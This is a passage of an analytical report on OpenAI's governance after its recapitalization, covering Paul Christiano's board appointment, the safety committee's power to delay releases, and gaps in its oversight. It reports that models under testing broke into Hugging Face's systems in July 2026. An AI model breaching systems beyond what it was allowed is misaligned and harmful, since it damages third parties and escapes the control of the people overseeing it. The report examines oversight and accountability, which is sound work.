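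Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem, and advised the US government on testing advanced models. He kept the government job but has to stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he has warned that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Given that view, he probably won't approve OpenAI's releases without scrutiny when he starts overseeing the company.

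His appointment clearly meets the Delaware Department of Justice's version of the requirement, under which at least two of the nonprofit's directors must stay off OpenAI Group's board. California's version is less clear. It calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which might mean that someone already on both boards had to leave OpenAI Group's. That reading would be unfortunate, because a new director with the right expertise is worth more than an existing one who gives up a seat, and the critics had asked for a newcomer.

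### How the nonprofit has used its powers

The best evidence is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its questions had held up other models as well, and that nobody had pushed back. So something like the delay example has happened, and the committee got its way. His testimony doesn't show what would happen if OpenAI badly wanted to release a model and the committee still refused. The public also doesn't know which models he meant or why the committee wanted more time.

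Taylor's testimony was less encouraging. He chairs both boards, and when a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he replied that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He may only have meant that the nonprofit doesn't run a laboratory, but he might have been expected to mention that its committee has the final say on safety.

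OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. Fortune reported the change in February 2026, in an article that Not For Private Gain cites. The change looks bad but probably has little legal effect, because a charity's certificate of incorporation sets its purpose and a tax return only describes it. OpenAI agreed with California to keep the mission in the nonprofit's certificate through the recapitalization. The Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including AGI's "safe development and distribution".

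A harder case came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain argued in September that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the break-in. OpenAI's staff had noticed suspicious activity in June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The group rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule.

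The evidence supports little more than "potentially." The rule concerns what directors consider when they make safety decisions, and employees can misjudge a danger without any director putting profit first. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Kolter's committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. The incident does show that the power to halt releases isn't enough, because the damage happened during testing, before any release. The committee also oversees development, but its members can step in only if someone tells them what is happening.

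The committee's members all work part-time and may not have much help overseeing the company. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit, which still had no chief executive, employed anyone to support that work. The group suggests that OpenAI Group may be failing in its duty to supply staff, but under the memorandum, the nonprofit seems at least as responsible. OpenAI Group must provide, free of charge, whatever staff and services the nonprofit reasonably requests for its mission, and the nonprofit's board decides any dispute about what is reasonable. If the committee lacks staff, the most likely reason is that the nonprofit's directors haven't asked for them.

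OpenAI's written safety rules were also out of date. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe enough to release, dated from April 2025, so it didn't mention the committee's agreed power to stop a release or that OpenAI now consisted of two organizations. OpenAI was supposed to update the framework before any model reached a "critical" level of danger. By September the company had put its forthcoming model, Astra, at that level for hacking ability, but it still hadn't published the update.

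In response to the incident, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, and in August it promised new safeguards and a revised framework. It also paused much of its work on Astra until that work met stricter security requirements, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August. When Christiano joined the following month, the OpenAI Foundation wrote that its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

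Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to say what the committee knew before the break-in and how the committee responded. It asked the company to include this in the annual public report on the mission that OpenAI Group must now publish. California's attorney general can put the same questions to OpenAI's managers at a quarterly meeting, without waiting for that report.
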